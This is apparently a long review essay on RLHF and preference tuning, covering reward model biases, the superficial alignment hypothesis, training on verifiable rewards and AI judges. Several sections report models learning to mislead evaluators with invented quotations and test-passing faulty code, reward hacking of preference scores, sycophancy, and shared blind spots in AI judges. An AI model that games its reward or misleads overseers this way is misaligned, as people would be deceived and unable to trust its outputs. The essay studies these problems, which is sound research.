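In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements and did not tell them which outputs came from the tuned model.

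| | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after tuning | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

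The outputs were barely more correct than before. In the middle column, evaluators did worse than chance. The people whose judgements supplied that reward had no time limit, so giving raters more time did not prevent the problem.

The tuned model's invented evidence was more convincing. For example, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the untuned model's usually failed the first test.

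Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with a person's about as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

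When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, outputs became more accurate and wrong ones misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The experiment used models of about 7 billion parameters and only two tasks, so it doesn't show how often today's much stronger assistants mislead people.

In a passage from August 2024 on Simon Willison's Weblog, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check". He argued that it rewards what looks good to people instead of what solves their problem, and that a language model soon learns to exploit the difference. Wen and colleagues' results fit this well. But "just" is an overstatement, because Sharma and colleagues found that truthfulness also helps an answer win.

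Karpathy added that nobody had convincingly used reinforcement learning with real objectives on language models at scale in an open domain. This is out of date for mathematics and programming, where developers now train on verifiable rewards. His harder examples, such as summarising an article or telling a joke, still have no automatic check for which answer is best.

### Biases in current reward models

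In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. They took questions that each model could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then gave the user's wrong answer the highest score in 24% to 63% of cases, and the leader did so in 31%. The four recent models all did better than the older one, but they still gave lower scores to correct answers that began with an expression of doubt.

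Length bias has reversed in some newer models. The older model rated long-winded correct answers above short ones, while several newer ones penalised length so much that they sometimes rated a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared such biases with people's preferences. They rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Across reward models and language models used as judges, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For the reward models, conflicts were most common over jargon and vagueness (more than 50%) and least common over lists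 (about 15%), because people liked lists too.

The training data contained only a slight preference for jargon. When one answer used it and the other didn't, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a score advantage of

ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

Raters' 54.4% preference for jargon is small, but a reward model that adds 0.18 for jargon ranks the version with jargon higher every time the two answers are otherwise equal. Tuning then magnifies the difference. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the exact solution to the tuning objective multiplies the odds of the version with jargon by about 6,800. A real run would stop well short of that, but it can still turn a slight majority preference into something the model does constantly.

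### Why rare questions hide the problem

Raters can seldom check answers to rare questions, so they rely more on how an answer reads. Suppose raters choose the correct answer when they can check it and the more polished one when they can't. The first two rows of the table are invented, and the others follow from them.

| | Common questions | Rare questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that raters can check | 90% | 10% |
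| Pairs in which the more polished answer is the correct one | 80% | 50% |
| Raters choose the correct answer | 98% | 55% |
| Raters choose the more polished answer | 82% | 95% |

A reward model that scored answers only on polish would match the raters' choices 82% of the time on common questions, which is better than most real reward models do. On rare questions it would match them 95% of the time but pick the correct answer only half the time, no better than chance. Testing it against ratings alone would therefore make it look best on rare questions, and its errors there would show up only if someone checked the facts.

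As with confident wording, a reward model could learn this rule from common questions alone and apply it to rare ones, much as the X-ray network applied its rule at new hospitals.

Standard tests may miss this because they can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches datasets for superficial features that predict the labels. It found that headers helped predict the preferred answer in RewardBench2's section on factual accuracy. Asking a reward model to explain its verdict doesn't guarantee sound judgement either. *R-Align* (2026) found that reward models that write out their reasoning often reached the right verdict for unsound reasons, at a rate of 59% for one model on HelpSteer3.

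None of these experiments tested the argument by comparing the same cue on common and rare questions. Sharma and colleagues came close when they collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. For each misconception, five crowd workers without internet access compared a persuasive answer that agreed with it and an answer that corrected it and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the difficulty rose. At the hardest level, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

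This would follow from the argument if difficulty stood in for rarity, but the two are different. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true, and a misconception can be hard to spot because many people believe it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results also show that people who can't check a claim don't automatically side with the user. In all three of their collections, raters favoured agreement less when a claim about the user's own actions was unverifiable than when it was valid, though these claims concerned private experiences rather than obscure facts.

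### What corrections achieve

Developers can reduce some biases without collecting new ratings. Fein and colleagues gave each reward model pairs of correct answers, one concise and one wordy, and recorded the network's internal activity as a list of numbers, h. The average difference between wordy and concise answers gives a direction, p, scaled to length one. They then removed that component before the network computed its score:

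corrected activity = h − (p · h) p

In the older model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the bias against expressions of doubt, but it did not work for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement also made the reward models less likely to side with users who were right.

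Other methods target several cues at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five features of style, including length and the number of paragraphs, when the reward model is used. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test of real comparisons in which people rejected the longer answer even though it had at least as much formatting. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which the cue points to the wrong answer. However, *DynaCF* (2026) notes that many corrections work only on cues that people have already identified.

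Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer contained the added cue. This reduced conflicts with the human majority only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers did not win more often, with mixed results. On Stack, the resulting model wrote much shorter answers and beat the ordinary tuned model 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

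Suppressing one cue can also make a language model rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that lost points for every 100 tokens in an answer. Answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Its score on a multiple-choice exam did not change. The length penalty caused the harm, since tuning without it changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

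A developer who measured only length would have called this correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out such a substitution. They recommend tuning a language model against the corrected reward and then checking the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of its answers together.

Better instructions may also help. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the text that Claude 2's reward model scored, the answers chosen using those scores were less sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tuned a small model using language models as judges. Judging criteria that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness led to inappropriate agreement about three percentage points more often than criteria that played those values down. Replacing human raters with a language model therefore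 doesn't remove the bias if its instructions reward pleasing the user.

There is less evidence for using more skilled raters. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, and the tuned models still misled them, but the study did not compare them with experts or novices. Wen and colleagues list several ways AI could help raters, including written critiques of answers, extra test cases for programs, and debates between models. One paper they cite, by McAleese and colleagues (2024), reports in its title that critiques from language models help catch bugs. But Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work hasn't tested whether the help exposes subtle, misleading errors, the kind that tuning made more common in their experiment.

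Ratings do carry information about quality. On Stack, more than half of the reward gain was unrelated to length, and Lambert writes that training on preferences alone also improves mathematics and coding. Claude 2's reward model scored a well-explained correction higher than flattery on most misconceptions.

However, that information is often not enough in the hardest cases. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with the user, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and let the reward model pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a truthful answer only about a quarter of the time, although a perfect judge could have found one about three quarters of the time.

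## Does preference fine-tuning teach reasoning?

LeCun and Chollet both doubted that human feedback teaches a language model to reason. They could be right if a model gains nearly all its ability in pretraining, since no kind of tuning would then add much. Researchers have tested this idea in several ways, but most studied supervised fine-tuning or a mixture of methods, so only a small part of their evidence concerns tuning on human ratings.

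### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and later tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers. Most came from question-and-answer sites, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. Raters played no part in the training. Crowd workers then compared the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the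 time and DaVinci003's 65% of the time, although OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with RLHF.

This shows that a good pretrained model can do well without ratings, but not that ratings add nothing. LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different pretrained networks, and starting from the better one may have mattered more than the tuning. The crowd workers also judged overall quality, which depends partly on style.

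Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took answers from tuned models and checked which token the pretrained version would have written next at each position. For Llama 2's smallest chat model, the two versions had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's choice was among the pretrained model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were mainly words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the pretrained model would also have written "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight.

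But in this test the pretrained model predicts each token from the text the tuned model has already written. It may predict the same last step of a calculation as the tuned model even if it could not have produced the first step itself. Counting changed tokens also gives every token equal weight, even though a single digit can make an answer wrong.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on tasks with right and wrong answers, using up to 10,000 examples of one task at a time. They had GPT-4o classify the Llama 3 models' mistakes on two of the tasks, school mathematics and questions that require several facts in sequence. Formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling with more.

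They also tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task. GPT-4o then chose between the two models' answers.

| Task and training examples | Correct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, general examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Mathematics, mathematics examples | 46.5% | 0.24% |
| Several-fact questions, general examples | 21% | 20% |
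| Several-fact questions, examples of the task | 36% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the model that got 85% of the problems wrong. A reward model trained on such preferences would score a helpful manner above correct arithmetic. Human raters might have done better, since they can check a school problem. But the result weakens LIMA's evidence, which also rests on preferences between answers.

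In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the change is superficial. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained Llama 2 to imitate the chat version. This layer turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They counted whatever the adjusted model gained as superficial.

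| Llama 2 model | School mathematics | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, pretrained | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7 billion, new last layer | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7 billion, chat version | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13 billion, pretrained | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13 billion, new last layer | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13 billion, chat version | 32.4% | 71% |

On average, the new layer recovered 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. It also removed all the unsafe and toxic answers in the tests. But it did not ensure correct arithmetic. When asked for the total price of some pastries, the adjusted model copied the chat model's orderly steps and correctly worked out costs of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

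### Superficiality as the length of a program

These studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a common measure. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

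The program's length excludes the model's weights and standard software libraries, but includes everything else needed to adapt the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model.

The researchers built programs in three ways. Some put instructions and examples in the prompt, some fine-tuned the model on a few examples, and some attached a small set of extra weights. To shorten the text in a program, they compressed it with the model itself. A text to which the model gives probability p takes about

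−log₂ p bits

so a sentence with a probability of one in a million takes only about 20 bits. Text that the model already finds likely adds little to the program's length.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three pretrained models scored below 30% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), about the size of a short paragraph of uncompressed text, raised Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4%, and even the longest programs did not do much better.

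This explains how both LIMA and its critics can be right. A model may need very little new information to reach most of its score, but a great deal to gain the last few points. Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that models kept improving with more examples, were measuring those last few points. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried changing only the last layer, as Chen and colleagues had done, and found that this gave neither short programs nor high scores. They see no reason to reserve the word "superficial" for such changes.

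They then compared models before and after post-training, which is all the tuning that follows pretraining. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for another model, SmolLM3.

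Every figure is an upper bound, because no procedure can find the shortest possible program in general. The researchers also measure only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. The combination to a safe, for example, takes only a few bits to write down but may take a long time to find. Post-training for both models had also included training data for GSM8K and for the test of instruction following, which may explain part of the improvement.

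### Which of these results concern ratings?

| Study | Training it examined |
|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Lin and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning in two models, with RLHF added in a third |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Chen and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together |
| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Prompts, supervised fine-tuning and extra weights, then all of post-training together |

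Only Lin and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of ratings. They compared Llama 2's chat model with Vicuna, which other developers made from the same pretrained model using only supervised fine-tuning. For both, only 5% to 7% of output tokens were outside the pretrained model's three most likely tokens. RLHF therefore did not visibly move the chat model further from the pretrained model than supervised fine-tuning moved Vicuna, though the two were also trained on different example answers.

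Together, the studies show that pretraining supplies most of what a tuned assistant uses, and that further training can still improve its reasoning. They don't settle whether training on ratings can produce that improvement. The most successful recent method of training models to reason mostly doesn't use ratings.

### Training on answers that a program can check

The best-documented case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes two models. For the first, R1-Zero, it took a pretrained network and skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether. Each training step went as follows:

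1. The program picked 32 questions with known answers or tests, mostly from mathematics, programming and science.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, first its reasoning and then a final answer.
3. A program checked each final answer, for instance by comparing a number with the correct one or by running code. It also checked that the reasoning was in the required format, but not whether it was sound.
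4. The training procedure made answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

To compare answers, DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation. Each answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes it up or down, is

(its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If none is right, all 16 earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce.

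R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. No rater compared any of its answers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because the models being trained find ways to exploit them in long runs.

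However, DeepSeek says the network's pretraining text already contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built the second model, R1, in four stages and published scores after each. The table includes results on ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, where a judge scores the answers, and on short factual questions from SimpleQA.

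| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% | 30.3% |
| R1 after a few thousand example answers | 59.0% | 50.1% | 17.8% |
| After training on verifiable rewards | 74.0% | 55.8% | 28.2% |
| After more examples, including writing | 78.1% | 62.1% | 24.9% |
| After verifiable and preference rewards together | 79.8% | 87.6% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on the preference score led the model to exploit it. The final stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points and the AIME score by less than two. The company's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged the 66,000 pairs behind the helpfulness score, so even these preferences did not come directly from people.

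The table is the clearest published sign that preference rewards and verifiable rewards improve different things. The comparison is imperfect because the final stage used both kinds of reward, and a model that already scores 78% has less room to improve. The last column matters for rare questions. R1 solved four fifths of the competition problems but correctly answered only three in ten of the factual questions, no more than R1-Zero did.

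Reasoning models also look different on Lin and colleagues' token test. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's written reasoning. The differences between ordinary chat models and pretrained ones faded as an answer went on. But the share of tokens that differed between the reasoning model and small models without such training fell to about 20% and then rose again to about 30%. A small model that had also learned from R1 agreed with the large one much more often, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. The differences clustered at the beginnings of sentences, in words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". A well-placed "Wait" can change the course of a calculation, even though such words look like matters of style.

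### New abilities or better aim?

A model that scores higher after such training may have learned something new. It may instead have become better at producing solutions that it could already find with luck. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

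pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Invented figures for two problems show why the number of attempts matters.

| | Easier problem | Harder problem | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model four times as good on a single attempt and removed its ability to solve the harder problem at all.

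Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their pretrained or less trained versions overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

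Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 school problems that the pretrained model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

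By contrast, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one solved more problems than it had before the training, no matter how many attempts it was allowed. Example answers can therefore teach a model methods that it would hardly ever have found by itself.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, replied that the test is biased against this kind of training. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight attempts. Its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is practically 100%, so further practice on it can't raise that score, but can still make the model's answers more alike and hurt it on other problems. In their run, the model spent most of its later training on problems it nearly always solved. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, its score on two hard tests rose from 37.3%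 to 37.7% with one attempt and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

After training, the model could solve some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the original could solve. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model beat the original on difficult tests where each had 256 attempts per problem. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly concludes that learning hard problems can extend what a model can solve, but that the model forgets easier ones in the subjects it practises most.

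"New" and "sharpened" abilities may also not always be distinct. If a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. This would look like a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) tested this by training models only on separate simple skills and then giving them problems that combined several. After training, the models could solve combinations that they could not solve before.

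Other experiments support the view that most of the reasoning ability comes from the pretrained model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters solve 120 AIME problems, and inserted the trained model's token only where the two models ranked different tokens first, which was at about 4% of positions. The pretrained model's score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making it begin with the word "Alright" produced about a third of the gain. The pretrained model still wrote the other 96% of the tokens, but the inserted tokens influenced what it wrote, and its solutions became nearly twice as long.

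This also changes what Lin and colleagues' result means, because a chat model may differ from its pretrained version at few positions and still reason much better. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training improved what models wrote but did little to change how they represent arithmetic errors internally.

### How likely must the right answer be at the start?

Tuning can't raise a probability of zero, and a very rare answer may never be generated and so never rewarded. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by rewarding models only for producing one particular film quotation. In some runs, they first used supervised fine-tuning to make the quotation more likely.

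| Model | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with examples first | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with examples first | 42.8% | 100% |

Much of the difference comes from how often each answer is sampled. With 16 attempts per step, as in DeepSeek's training, an answer with a 3.52% probability appears at least once in 44% of steps, while one with a 0.48% probability appears in only 7%.

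The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%. When a language model gave partial credit for five intermediate results, the success rate rose to 92.2%. Some of the successful solutions combined steps differently from the researchers' example solution. The limit that Yue and colleagues observed therefore comes partly from all-or-nothing rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a planned sequence of training problems as another way around this limit.

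Partial credit did not help in every case. When the researchers had first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, it relearned many of the intermediate steps but never gave the right final answer. Partial credit also required someone to know which five results to look for. This is easy for one competition problem with a published solution but much harder for a legal question on which experts disagree.

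The experiment suggests one way ratings could teach reasoning. Training works much the same whether a program or a person gives the reward, so raters who could reliably recognise good intermediate steps would give useful rewards. Raters who can't check the steps would reward convincing arguments instead, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

Clay and colleagues also gave models completely random rewards. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved on mathematics tests when trained only on mathematical prompts, because the training reinforced what the model already tended to write. Under similar conditions, a version of Olmo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K. Since a model can improve with random rewards, a better mathematics score after tuning on ratings doesn't prove that the raters taught it anything.

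### Computation per token, and the proofs of 2026

LeCun's main argument against reasoning in language models was that a model uses the same amount of computation on every token, which is roughly true. DeepSeek's model, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. But a model can write more tokens for a harder question, and each new token depends on those before it. A 20,000-token answer takes at least 40 times as much computation as a 500-token one.

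R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on difficult ones, although DeepSeek says it still sometimes reasons too long about easy questions. R1-Zero learned to write longer solutions from verifiable rewards alone. Training on ratings can also make answers longer, but Singhal and colleagues' experiments show that the extra length may just be more description.

A model's written steps don't always show how it reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model rewarded only for correct answers may write reasoning that doesn't determine its answer, or that doesn't lead a reader to the same answer. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, while a long proof is much stronger evidence because every step has to be correct.

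In autumn 2026, AI systems produced such proofs for problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate methods. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

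Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. In November, both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

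These results refute the broad claim that language models can only retrieve memorised methods. No contractor could have supplied the answers. A model may still have built its proofs from many familiar steps, but mathematicians also build proofs this way.

### How much of this do ratings explain?

Preference fine-tuning probably doesn't teach much reasoning. Computers can check proofs and programs, so companies can train models on them without raters. Such training gave R1-Zero strong reasoning without any preference data. In Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe, RLHF barely changed the mathematics scores, and NVIDIA's team kept mathematics out of its RLHF stage.

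However, these recipes leave reasoning to other stages, so they don't test how much reasoning a company could teach with ratings if it tried. Lambert's observation that preference training alone also improves mathematics and coding suggests that it has some effect on reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have published too little about the models behind the proofs to rule out a contribution from ratings. Even R1-Zero needed further work to make its answers easy to read, and people's preferences are a natural guide for that work.

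Success at proofs doesn't carry over to all work that requires reasoning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. Measured against the employee standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

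In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch tested finished models, so we can't tell from its results whether different training would have prevented these faults. But no program can check which finding matters most, and a model that prefers its own weaker work is a poor substitute for a person who can recognize better work.

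## Can the gaps be closed without ever more raters?

In the Zipf example, raising coverage from 80% to 90% took more than 100 million comparisons. Companies have four main ways to avoid paying people for all of them. They can have language models do the rating, train models on written principles, reward answers that meet a list of criteria, or choose more carefully which questions people rate.

### Language models as raters

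Anthropic introduced AI raters in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model answered a prompt, criticised its answer against one principle and rewrote it. After several rounds, the researchers trained the model on the final versions. A language model then read pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle, and the researchers used these choices to train the reward model. People did not label any answers as harmful or harmless. Anthropic could change the goal by editing the principles instead of paying for new labels.

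*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared AI raters with human ones. Google researchers asked PaLM 2, a large language model, which of two answers was better, then asked again with the order swapped, because models tend to favour one position. They then tuned one model on PaLM 2's preferences and another on people's, and had people judge the results.

| | Tuned on AI preferences | Tuned on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
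| Summaries preferred to the untuned model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the untuned model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (untuned model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Combining both kinds of preference worked no better than using human ones alone.

The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, and the gap has since widened. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives 2026 prices of $1 to more than $10 for a human preference and less than one cent for an AI preference. At one cent each, raising coverage from 80% to 90% in the Zipf example would cost about $1 million instead of $136 million.

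Price would then no longer be the obstacle. But while a rater can check two summaries of a Reddit post against the post itself, a rater comparing two answers about Kazakh inheritance law has to know the law or look it up.

### When an AI judge can be trusted

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong AI judges agree with people more than 80% of the time on general chat, and that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. Judges also tend to favour their own output.

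Model judges do well when they are given the right answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge marked answers to legal questions using the official answers, and agreed with people 88.3% of the time. Most of the disagreements came from the judge being too strict. When it marked an answer correct, people agreed nearly 99% of the time.

AI raters did less well in other tests. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters marked a chatbot's answers to students' questions about policies. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.40 on whether answers were grounded in the documents the chatbot had retrieved, but only 0.14 on whether they were correct. GPT-5.4 gave higher marks for correctness than people did. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that AI grades on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the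 examiners' marks. The examiners noted that the best model's written judgments could look professional to non-experts despite serious errors of logic.

These studies used different judges and tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they fit Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a judge's accuracy closely follows the underlying model's ability to solve the problems, especially in mathematics and programming. If a model can't answer a rare question, a copy of it will probably judge answers to that question poorly.

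A different model may not be much better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more when models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, particularly among models tuned to follow instructions.

Suppose that two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, the figure is

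0.2² + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured that correlation between models that judged the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove the shared blind spot. A larger panel has the same limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that every judge endorses.

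Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI preferences have little noise but more bias. With enough competent human raters, the noise averages out. Asking one AI judge 25 times mostly repeats its bias, and Kim and colleagues note that training repeatedly on the same AI annotator can lead to overfitting. Lambert describes later work in which people label the difficult cases and AI labels the rest. This saves a lot of money on common questions, but people still have to label the rare ones, which cost the most per judgement.

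### Teaching the principles themselves

In its original form, constitutional AI uses principles to produce training labels, and the model has to infer the principles from those labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of the rules as well. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It adds the relevant safety rules to each prompt, has a model write reasoning and an answer that refer to them, and then deletes the rules from the prompt.
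3. It fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted.
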